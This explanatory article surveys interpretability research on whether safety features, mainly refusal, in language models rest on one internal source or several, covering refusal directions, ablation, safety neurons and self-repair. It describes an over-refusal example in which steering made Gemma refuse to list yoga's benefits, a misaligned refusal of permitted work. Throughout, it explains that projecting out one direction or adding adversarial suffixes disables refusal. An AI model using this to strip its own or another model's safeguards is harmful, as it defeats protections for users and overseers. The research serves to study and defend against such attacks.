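# Single-Sourced and Redundantly Encoded Safety Features in Neural Networks

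## What it means for a safety feature to have one source or several

A safety feature is something inside a neural network that affects whether the network behaves safely. It may be a signal, such as the one that makes a chatbot refuse a dangerous request; a mechanism, such as the steps by which the chatbot recognises that a request is dangerous; or a store of knowledge, such as what the network has learned about nerve agents. These features form during training, without anyone writing them in by hand. Researchers look for them afterwards, mostly with methods from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks.

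Some safety features depend on one location in the network, so changing that location changes the behaviour. Others have several sources, any one of which can produce the behaviour alone. Having a single source makes a feature easier to monitor or switch off, but also more vulnerable to damage. Removing a part and checking whether the behaviour stops is not enough to tell which arrangement a model has, because the behaviour continues both when the part does nothing and when it has a duplicate.

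### Layers, the residual stream and directions

Nearly all the relevant research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, and every layer reads from the stream and adds to it in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from other token positions. Then a block of simple units, or neurons, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, write the update at layer ℓ as

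$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. What matters here is the plus signs. The stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. A signal that enters at layer 5 is therefore still there at layer 20 unless some component in between adds its opposite, and components in different layers can all add to the same signal.

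Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions that represent concepts instead of single neurons. A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, and a direction is a vector in the space of those activations along which a concept's strength varies. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation. It works well for many concepts, but some are known to lie on a curved surface or across several interacting subspaces.

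Sentiment is a convenient neutral example. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, wrote template film reviews containing either positive adjectives or negative ones and recorded the residual stream at each adjective. The simplest of their methods subtracts the average activation for the negative set N from the average for the positive set P:

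$$w = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a_n$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. Four other methods, including a trained classifier and a clustering algorithm, found similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them.

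Once a researcher has a direction w, removing it from an activation h takes one line. Measure how far h extends along w and subtract exactly that much:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With h = (5, 2) and w = (1, 1), the dot product h·w is 7 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 3.5 times w and leaves (1.5, −1.5), whose dot product with w is zero. The part of h at right angles to w is unchanged. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component or direction to see what depends on it. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of w while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way or the other.

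### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but later layers may not use it. A sufficiently flexible probe may also compute the concept itself from other information in the activations.

Showing that a model uses a direction requires an intervention. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and projected out the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while projecting out random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. So the model does rely on the sentiment direction, but it also seems to use other information, because 62% is still above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

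Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe reads differ from those a model uses to answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to judge factual statements as true or false and to answer wrongly, and they studied a probe that reads truth from its activations. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary, they ranked the items by how strongly the probe weighs them and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating items that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 items and 27% with 54. Ablating items that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random items flipped 1%. On held-out statements the gap between the shared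 and probe-only items narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only items had some effect on the answers, but removing them mostly shifted the probe's own reading. This result covers only one model on one task, but it is a reason not to rely on a good probe to choose what to ablate.

Interventions can also fail to detect what a network uses. If removing something from the network changes its behaviour, and random removals of the same size do not, that is good evidence that the network uses what was removed. If behaviour stays the same, very little follows, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, redundant representations or alternative pathways may be sustaining it.

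### Three ways to build a refusal score

A feature is *single-sourced* when it depends on one identifiable location, so changing that location changes the behaviour. It is *distributed* when many components each hold some of it. It is *redundantly encoded* when several sources carry it and each is sufficient without the others. People often confuse the last two, but simple arithmetic can distinguish them.

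Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal score exceeds 3, and the score is the sum of what its sources add.

| Sources | Score, intact | Score with one source removed | Still refuses? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source of 4 | 4 | 0 | No | Single-sourced |
| Two sources of 2 | 4 | 2 | No | Distributed, not redundant |
| Two sources of 4 | 8 | 4 | Yes | Redundantly encoded |

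Two sources that each contribute 2 to refusal are less robust than one source that contributes 4, because losing either of the two is enough to stop refusal. If two sources each contribute 4, refusal still works when either one is lost.

Barez and colleagues give two scores that distinguish these cases. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when a researcher ablates a component. Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher ablates everything else. If the sources are the only components, the lone source of 4 has necessity 1 and sufficiency 1. Each source of 2 has necessity 1 and sufficiency 0, and each of the paired 4s has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1. A study that reports only necessity will score each of the paired 4s the same as a component with no role in the behaviour.

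These cases have names in the study of circuits, the subgraphs of a network that carry out a particular task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a component's incoming connections into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the component works only if all its inputs are present, as with the two sources of 2. In an OR gate, one input is enough, as with the two sources of 4. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share, so losing one removes only that share.

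The ADDER is in the refusal example as well, one step earlier. The score itself drops from 8 to 4 when one source of 4 goes. An experimenter who records the score sees an ADDER, and one who records only whether the model refuses sees an OR gate. Chen and colleagues build a toy transformer that makes this exact. Two attention heads each add 1 to a sum x, and a simple function reads x. (ReLU, a standard ingredient of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.)

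- If the reading function is ReLU(x − 1), the output is 1 with both heads in place and 0 with either missing, which is an AND gate.
- If it is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output is 1 with both heads or with either one, and 0 with neither, which is an OR gate.
- If it is plain ReLU(x), and one head adds 1.5 instead of 1, the output is 2.5, 1.5, 1 or 0 depending on which heads remain, which is an ADDER.

The AND gate and the OR gate use the same heads and differ only in how the next component responds to their sum.

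Redundancy therefore depends on the threshold and the input as well as the sources. If the refusal threshold rises from 3 to 5, the two sources of 4 become an AND gate, because 8 exceeds the threshold and 4 does not. If the threshold stays at 3 but a disguised request halves what each source adds, the model still refuses, at 2 + 2, but losing either source now ends refusal. A claim that a model's refusal is redundant thus holds for some range of inputs, and test results on blunt requests may not carry over to subtle ones.

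### Why removing one part at a time misses an OR gate

If a refusal feature has two sources and either is enough to make the model refuse, the model stops refusing only when both are removed at once. Testing the sources by removing one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither contributes to refusal.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, as when two stones hit a window at the same time and either alone would have broken it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) identifies it as one of two basic problems for interpretability methods that rely on counterfactual interventions, because it makes them systematically miss real causes.

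Automated searches do slightly better, but their results are misleading. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and permanently deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. In an OR pair, where either connection is enough, the algorithm deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which is now indispensable. The finished circuit contains only one source, so the feature looks single-sourced.

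Testing every pair of connections is impractical. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, which makes roughly 512 million pairs, and a feature with three copies would require testing triples.

An experimenter who only removes sources can expose an OR gate only by removing them together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a technique that instead copies activations from one run of a model into another. "Noising" puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to test which are necessary for a behaviour. "Denoising" puts normal activations into a corrupted run to test which are sufficient. Suppose the model is run on a harmless request, where the refusal score is 0, and the experimenter inserts what one source adds on a dangerous request. The score rises to 4 and the model refuses. The other source has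 the same effect when inserted alone, so denoising finds both. If each source adds only 2, testing them one at a time finds neither, because a score of 2 is too low for refusal. Even when denoising finds both sources, it cannot rule out a third copy. To do that, the experimenter has to ablate every known source together and check that the behaviour is gone.

Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They checked the labels in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. Removing one connection of an OR gate barely changed the output. Removing one connection of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while for ADDER gates removing two did much more damage than removing one. The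 OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates joined components with different functions, as one would expect if the OR gates hold spares. ADDER gates contributed most to the output. The sorting works only if the noising and denoising searches return circuits of about equal size. Otherwise it puts ADDER connections in the wrong class. Results from name completion in a tiny model also don't show how common OR gates are in the safety behaviour of a large one. Heimersheim and Nanda do suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. These are attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones.

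### Many carriers, one direction

How many sources a feature has depends on what counts as a location. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a transformer whose units compute simple logical operations on their inputs. Removing what one readable unit writes changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction error), because many units carry the same feature. But they carry it along a common direction, so projecting out that direction removes the feature from all of them at once. The feature is therefore highly redundant under unit ablation but single-sourced under direction ablation, and a statement about redundancy needs to name the intervention it refers to.

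When no single unit matters, the units may be duplicates, or each may hold a fragment of something that exists only in the combination. In a similar network, Oskin (2026), *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found that zeroing any one unit of a certain type barely changed the loss, while zeroing all of them cost 0.65 nats. To distinguish the two explanations, Oskin removed one layer's whole block of units and then added back a simplified version of its contribution, built from a chosen number of independent patterns. At the first layer, four patterns restored 95% of the effect, with about 180 units behind each pattern. At layers 9 and 10, it took around 256 patterns. Early layers therefore held many copies of a few operations, while late layers used a distributed code.

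The experiment also shows that searching by signal strength can mislead. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74–90% of the variation in the block's activity, yet at layer 10 it restored only 3.7% of the loss.

Oskin calls the early layers redundant, which is right if redundancy means repeated content. Under the stricter definition, each source must suffice alone, and repeated content is necessary but not enough to show that. A hundred and eighty units that each write a small portion of the same thing could together form one large adder, where losing one unit would barely weaken the feature but losing half would weaken it considerably. Showing redundancy in the stricter sense also requires testing whether the remaining units are strong enough when others are removed.

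### Copies and repeated readings

A signal can also appear in many places but have one origin. Because the residual stream carries forward whatever enters it, probes for a concept may work at every layer from 10 to 30, and all twenty-one may well be detecting the same signal.

The same thing happens across tokens. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories containing phrases like "John hates parties," and had it predict how John would feel about an invitation. They found that the model gathers the phrase's sentiment at the comma, which has no sentiment of its own, and that later attention heads read it there. To measure how much the words and the commas each mattered, they froze the attention patterns and swapped in activations from the opposite story ("John loves parties,"). Swapping the whole phrase cut the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Swapping the words while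 holding the commas fixed cut it by 38%, and swapping only the commas cut it by 37%.

Those figures add up almost exactly, which looks like an ADDER rather than a spare. The comma is also not an independent source. In an ordinary run its content comes from the words, so anything that corrupts the words' sentiment before the heads copy it will also corrupt the summary. Only an experimenter can change the words while holding the comma fixed.

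The model computes a true copy from the input by a separate route, so the copy survives when the other route is cut. Ordinary patching does not reveal the route. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which lets a change in one component reach only one chosen later component. This distinguishes two cases. In the first, component A influences the output through component B. In the second, A influences the output directly, and B, which also takes input from A, strengthens or weakens the effect. Patching A as a whole gives the same result for both. Neither case counts as redundancy, because B has nothing to pass on once A is removed.

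Repeated readings still give some protection. If the original location is damaged after the summary has formed, the summary remains usable, but earlier damage destroys both. A safety feature may therefore survive an edit to one late layer and still fail completely on a request worded so that the model's early layers don't detect the harm, because every later reading depends on the same missing signal.

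### Protective and hazardous features

Whether redundancy is desirable depends on what the feature does. Protective features, such as refusal or the recognition of harm, should keep working, while hazardous features, such as deception or weapons knowledge, are ones that developers want to detect, suppress or remove.

If the two sources, each adding 4 to the score, carry refusal, an attacker who has a copy of the model can find one source and project it out, and the model will still refuse. How much safety the second source adds depends on whether one event can defeat both. If the two sources instead carry the recipe for a nerve agent, and the model can give the recipe whenever the score exceeds 3, the model can still give it after the developer removes one source.

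Ablating only one source can lead to different mistakes for refusal and for dangerous knowledge. An engineer who ablates one of two sources of refusal and sees no change may prune it as unnecessary. Every refusal test will give the same result as before, even though the model now has only one source. A developer who ablates one of two stores of dangerous knowledge and sees no change may conclude that the store was irrelevant and look elsewhere, when removing the knowledge requires ablating both.

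A feature with a single source is easier to remove than one with a second, independent source, for developers and attackers alike. If each feature had only one source, a developer could remove hazardous knowledge by projecting out one direction, and an attacker could remove refusal with the same operation. Researchers can already make many models more or less likely to refuse by steering them along one direction, though Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that refusal resides only there.

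## How ordinary safety training stores refusal

Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals, training it to prefer better answers to worse ones, or both. These methods score only what the model writes, so they do not specify where in the network refusal should be stored or how many sources it should have.

A single direction can steer refusal in many models. Researchers have found other directions that also affect refusal, but redundant encoding is not the best explanation for most of that evidence.

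### One direction that stops and starts refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). For each model, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, as in the difference-in-means method for sentiment, to get a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best in trials.

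Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction throughout the network made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" here means that the models largely stopped refusing when the direction was removed, which wouldn't have happened if they had a complete backup outside it. "Sufficient" means that adding the direction to an otherwise intact model caused refusal. This is weaker than sufficiency with everything else ablated, because the later layers that turn the signal into a refusal were still working. A signal in the middle of a chain can pass both tests even if the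 steps before and after it are just as necessary.

The removal test also misses one kind of spare, because the difference in means combines every signal that is stronger on harmful requests. Suppose two spare signals each add 4, along perpendicular directions, whenever a request is harmful. The difference in means is then (4, 4), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0), which deletes both signals. The model therefore counts as single-sourced under direction ablation, even though damage to one mechanism would leave the other working.

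Several components can also write to the same direction. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. When they appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to make the model comply, the heads shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix, and their contributions fell sharply. The redundancy did not help because the same suffix affected all eight heads. The experiment used one suffix and one small model, and the paper does not test whether the heads can replace one another.

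The paper presents its result as proof that such a direction exists, not as a full account of refusal. It also says that the direction's meaning is unknown. The direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

### What several directions could mean

If researchers find several directions that each affect refusal, the directions may be spare copies. They may also serve different requests, measure partly the same signal, or feed one later component on which refusal depends. These arrangements predict different results when someone removes one direction:

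| If the directions are... | ...removing one of them should |
|---|---|
| Spare copies | leave refusal intact until the last copy is gone |
| For different requests | end refusal of some kinds of request and not others |
| Overlapping measurements of one signal | weaken the other directions as well |
| Inputs to one later component | leave the other inputs unchanged, but stop refusal if their total is now too low |

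### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added and stop it refusing harmful ones when removed, with little effect on ordinary answers.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Starting from N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, they formed every mixture with non-negative amounts of each:

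$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is a cone in which every direction was meant to control refusal. Researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions became less effective as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

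A five-dimensional cone may sound like five sources, but a single mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose a harmful request adds 2 along b₁ and 2 along b₂, and one later component sums the two and triggers refusal above 3. The intact score is 4. Now remove a direction of length 1 that mixes the two in amounts a and b, neither of them negative. The remaining score is

$$4 - 2(a+b)^2$$

Because a² + b² = 1, the term (a + b)² lies between 1 and 2, so the score falls between 0 and 2 and the model stops refusing. Adding 4 units of the same direction to a harmless request with a score of 0 raises the score to at least 4, so the model refuses. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone passes both tests, even though only one component of the model determines whether it refuses.

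If b₁ and b₂ were spare copies that each added 4, removing b₁ alone would not stop refusal, so b₁ would fail the removal test. If removing any one direction in a cone weakens refusal, that is evidence that the directions are not spare copies. Such a cone gives an attacker more directions to choose from, but the attacker still needs to defeat only one.

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether refusal directions affect one another. Perpendicular directions don't interfere at the layer where someone removes one of them, but later layers may mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-in-means direction weakened a perpendicular refusal direction in later layers, and the reverse was also true. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions λ and μ are *representationally independent* if, at every layer ℓ under study,

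$$\cos(x^{(\ell)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(\ell)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(\ell)}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

where x is the normal activation and x with the subscript −μ is the activation when μ has been missing from the start. In words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears.

Even under this constraint, the search found several refusal directions. Removing one of them made models answer harmful requests more often than removing a random direction did, though directions found later in the search had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and with four removed it exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction.

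This largely rules out overlap, at least at the last token of harmful prompts, where the researchers measured it. It also fits poorly with the directions being spare copies, since removing one spare should have changed nothing. The gradual increase looks more like directions that each contribute to a total, or that matter for different requests. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because trying a few directions from the cone and keeping the best for each prompt worked better than an equal number of random retries with one direction.

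The independence test cannot rule out a shared later component. In the example with two contributions of 2, removing b₁ leaves the contribution along b₂ at 2. If the rest of the activation vector is large, the two directions count as independent even though the same later component reads both. The test shows that the new directions don't work through the difference-in-means direction, because removing them leaves that direction almost unchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

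### Refusing for different reasons

Chat models refuse dangerous requests, but they also refuse questions that lack information, tasks beyond their abilities, and questions about human experiences they have not had. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, such as crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four concerned requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, unsupported or "humanizing" (treating the model as a person). The last was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

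In Gemma, the directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Directions from different samples of the same category nearly always had a similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

The researchers then removed one safety-derived direction and tested Gemma on 47 requests from each category, all of which it had refused before.

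| Kind of request | Still refused by Gemma |
|---|---|
| Crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics | 0% |
| Over-refusal test set | 4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% |
| General safety (two sets) | 11% and 15% |
| Incomplete | 34% |
| Ambiguous, unsupported, humanizing | 45% each |

In the four non-safety categories, refusal rates were between 11% and 49% across all three models. Only the Gemma figures compare the same model before and after, because the researchers chose the prompts based on which ones Gemma had refused.

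Removing the safety direction left 19% of Gemma's refusals in place, averaged over all 11 categories. These were mostly refusals of requests the model could not sensibly fulfil, so they provide little backup against a request for help with a crime. The result rules out a single direction that accounts for every refusal and supports different directions for different requests. These directions are not fully separate, however, because removing the safety direction also ended more than half of the non-safety refusals.

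In the same study, removing a single direction could undo most of Gemma's refusals, although the results for individual categories look like redundancy at first. On a pool of 227 requests that Gemma had refused, removing any one of ten of the 11 category directions undid at most 4% of refusals, and removing the direction for crime undid 14%. Single directions built from a mixture of categories could have a much larger effect. The most effective kind undid 79% of refusals on average, including 96% of the safety and content-policy refusals and 35% of the others.

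The experiment can't show whether the category directions were poor estimates of one underlying signal or the mixed direction captured several signals that rise together. Either way, removing one direction ends nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals, so they are single-sourced under direction ablation. Before calling refusal redundant because it survives the removal of one direction, researchers need to check whether removing a better-chosen direction would stop it.

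Steering gave more uniform results. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones, but the wording of the refusals varied by direction. Every refusal in the test cited the model's limitations when steering used the humanizing or unsupported direction, while most safety directions produced refusals about harm or ethics. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control for whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

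The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence of overlap than they look, because directions have little room to differ when a model refuses nearly everything. The non-safety directions also reached near-total refusal a little more gradually. A sparse autoencoder provides further evidence of overlap. The researchers listed the 1,000 dictionary items most associated with each kind of refusal, and at layer 20 of Gemma, 893 items appeared on all 11 lists. Part of that overlap may come from the method, since ten of the lists used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

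### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the few standard tokens that the chat template adds after it. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less when the closing template tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

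Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. The researchers therefore asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm.

- For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".
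- For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", as did reversing the harmfulness direction.

The bomb example is the more informative test of the refusal direction. The direction pushed the model towards a negative answer even when that answer denied the danger, whereas a direction that represented harm should have strengthened "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by prompting words of refusal, after a reader of their forum post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer.

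These results show that recognition and refusal are separate signals, but not that recognition is a backup for refusal. The simplest reading is that recognising harm leads to refusing, so a failure at either step lets the request through. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar failure in some languages with less training data, where the model's activations still indicate that a request is harmful but do not trigger refusal.

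In all these cases the model still recognizes the harmful request but complies anyway. A developer can use that recognition by adding a monitor such as Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard, which classifies requests by the model's own harmfulness signal. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard's accuracy was 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The monitor adds a second safeguard outside the model's own refusal mechanism. A fine-tuning method in *HARC* (2026) instead strengthens the link between recognition and refusal inside the model by tying the two directions together, but it does not add a second route.

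The study also offers the best evidence for a shared later component. Harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a forum post about another open model, likewise found that subcategories of harm do not share one direction. So a model may have one signal for weapons and another for fraud, with both leading to much the same refusal signal. If so, counting the harm signals would overstate the protection, because suppressing the shared refusal signal would disable them all. Comparing directions does not prove this. Proof would require tracing the path from each harm signal to refusal and showing that no other path remains.

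### Thousands of neurons, shared with helpfulness

Counting neurons gives much larger numbers than counting directions. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) safety-trained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about seven billion parameters each, using a method that only rescaled neuron activations. They ranked neurons by how much their activity differed before and after this training, then copied the activations of the top 20,000 from each safety-trained model into its earlier version as it generated text.

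The earlier version regained over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety performance. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no such effect. When the researchers repeated the training with five different random seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues call these neurons sparse because they make up only 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, but that is still 20,000 neurons. Safety improved gradually as the researchers copied more of them. This fits many small contributions better than a few neurons that could each produce safe behaviour alone, so safety here looks distributed at the level of neurons. The copying experiment shows only that the set is sufficient for safe behaviour. To learn whether the other 95% or so contain a backup, researchers would also have to disable the set in the safety-trained model and check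 whether it still behaves safely.

Many of the same neurons also matter for helpfulness. The researchers trained one version of each model for safety and another for helpfulness, and found about 15,000 neurons that were important in both. They copied the helpful version's activations for those neurons into the safe version. Llama 2 became more helpful, but its harm score (lower is safer) rose by 9.7, about as much as safety training had lowered it in the main experiment (from −2.4 to −11.8). Copying in the other direction made the helpful version safer and less helpful.

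Safety and helpfulness therefore need different activity from the same neurons. Disabling these neurons to test or change safety would also affect helpfulness. A safeguard made of neurons that serve another purpose can fail when a developer trains the model for that purpose.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) use the word "redundant" in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a study of model weights. They made models refuse more requests involving hate or crime by switching off rows of weights, each of which produces one output number inside a layer. They chose the rows with two different scoring methods. The two sets had few rows in common, but switching off either set increased these refusals while keeping refusal of harmless requests low. Switching off random rows from the same layers did not work.

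This shows that several different edits can make a model refuse, but not that the unedited model has several sources of refusal. The edits may all act on one later signal, for example by removing different things that normally suppress it. Eswar and colleagues say they test whether their sets of rows are sufficient, not whether they are necessary. By "redundant" they mean that many sets can produce the effect, which leaves open whether refusal in the original model would survive damage.

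### How adversarial training changes the layout

Safety training can also include adversarial training, which deliberately disturbs a model so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbances. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. The first had only its original safety training. The second had further training with disturbances to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. The third had latent adversarial training, which disturbs activations inside the network, in this case the residual stream at layer 4.

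The researchers expected the internal disturbances to spread refusal out. To check, they computed the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along the strongest patterns. They also removed each model version's own refusal direction and tested that version on 520 harmful requests.

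| Training | Variation in strongest pattern | Variation in second pattern | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| With disturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| With disturbed residual stream | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training made refusal more concentrated. Two patterns accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original. The training did not clearly change how much refusal survived, because the two amounts, 16.9% and 20.4%, have overlapping margins of error. The number of sources also cannot be inferred from concentration, since the strongest pattern in a layer may matter little, as Oskin found.

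The version trained with perturbed embeddings is the best candidate for having a second source of refusal, since it still refused 38% of requests after its main direction was removed. But removing the direction found in the latent version reduced refusal more than removing the other directions, in all three models. At least part of the 38% therefore remained because the first removal was imprecise. To show that the rest comes from a second source, researchers would have to find that source and remove it together with the main direction.

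## Self-repair when a component is removed

When researchers remove a component from a language model, the damage is often smaller than the component's contribution, because later components change what they add and partly preserve the behaviour. This is called self-repair. It happens within a single run of the model and leaves the parameters unchanged, unlike relearning, in which further training restores unlearned knowledge. A backup is a component that matters little in the intact model but a lot once another component is removed.

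If refusal survived damage in this way, it might count as redundantly encoded. However, a component that merely stops cancelling a signal, or a rescaling step at the end of the network, can produce the same measurement as a true backup, even though neither would keep a model refusing.

### Name movers and their backups

The best-known backups help GPT-2 Small continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested their sorting of gates on the same task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured the model's preference for the right name in logits, the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

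They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main route has three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

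Three attention heads, called name movers, raise the score of the name they attend to. Two others, called negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to, which may limit the penalty in training when the model is wrong.

To check whether they had missed any copies, the researchers disabled all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. This removes the particular name but preserves the fact that the head outputs a name. The logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads were now writing the name. The researchers called the eight with the most direct influence backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two copied "John".

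A circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable copies can still reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. To expose such gaps, Wang and colleagues remove the same components K from their circuit C and from the full model M, and compare the average logit gap F that remains:

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

If the circuit C includes only one of the two copies, removing that copy stops C from working but not the full model M, so the difference between them is large. For a complete circuit, the difference is small whichever set of components K is removed. The tested circuit met this standard when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Some of the model's responses to damage remained unexplained after months of work on one narrow task in a tiny model.

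### The Hydra effect

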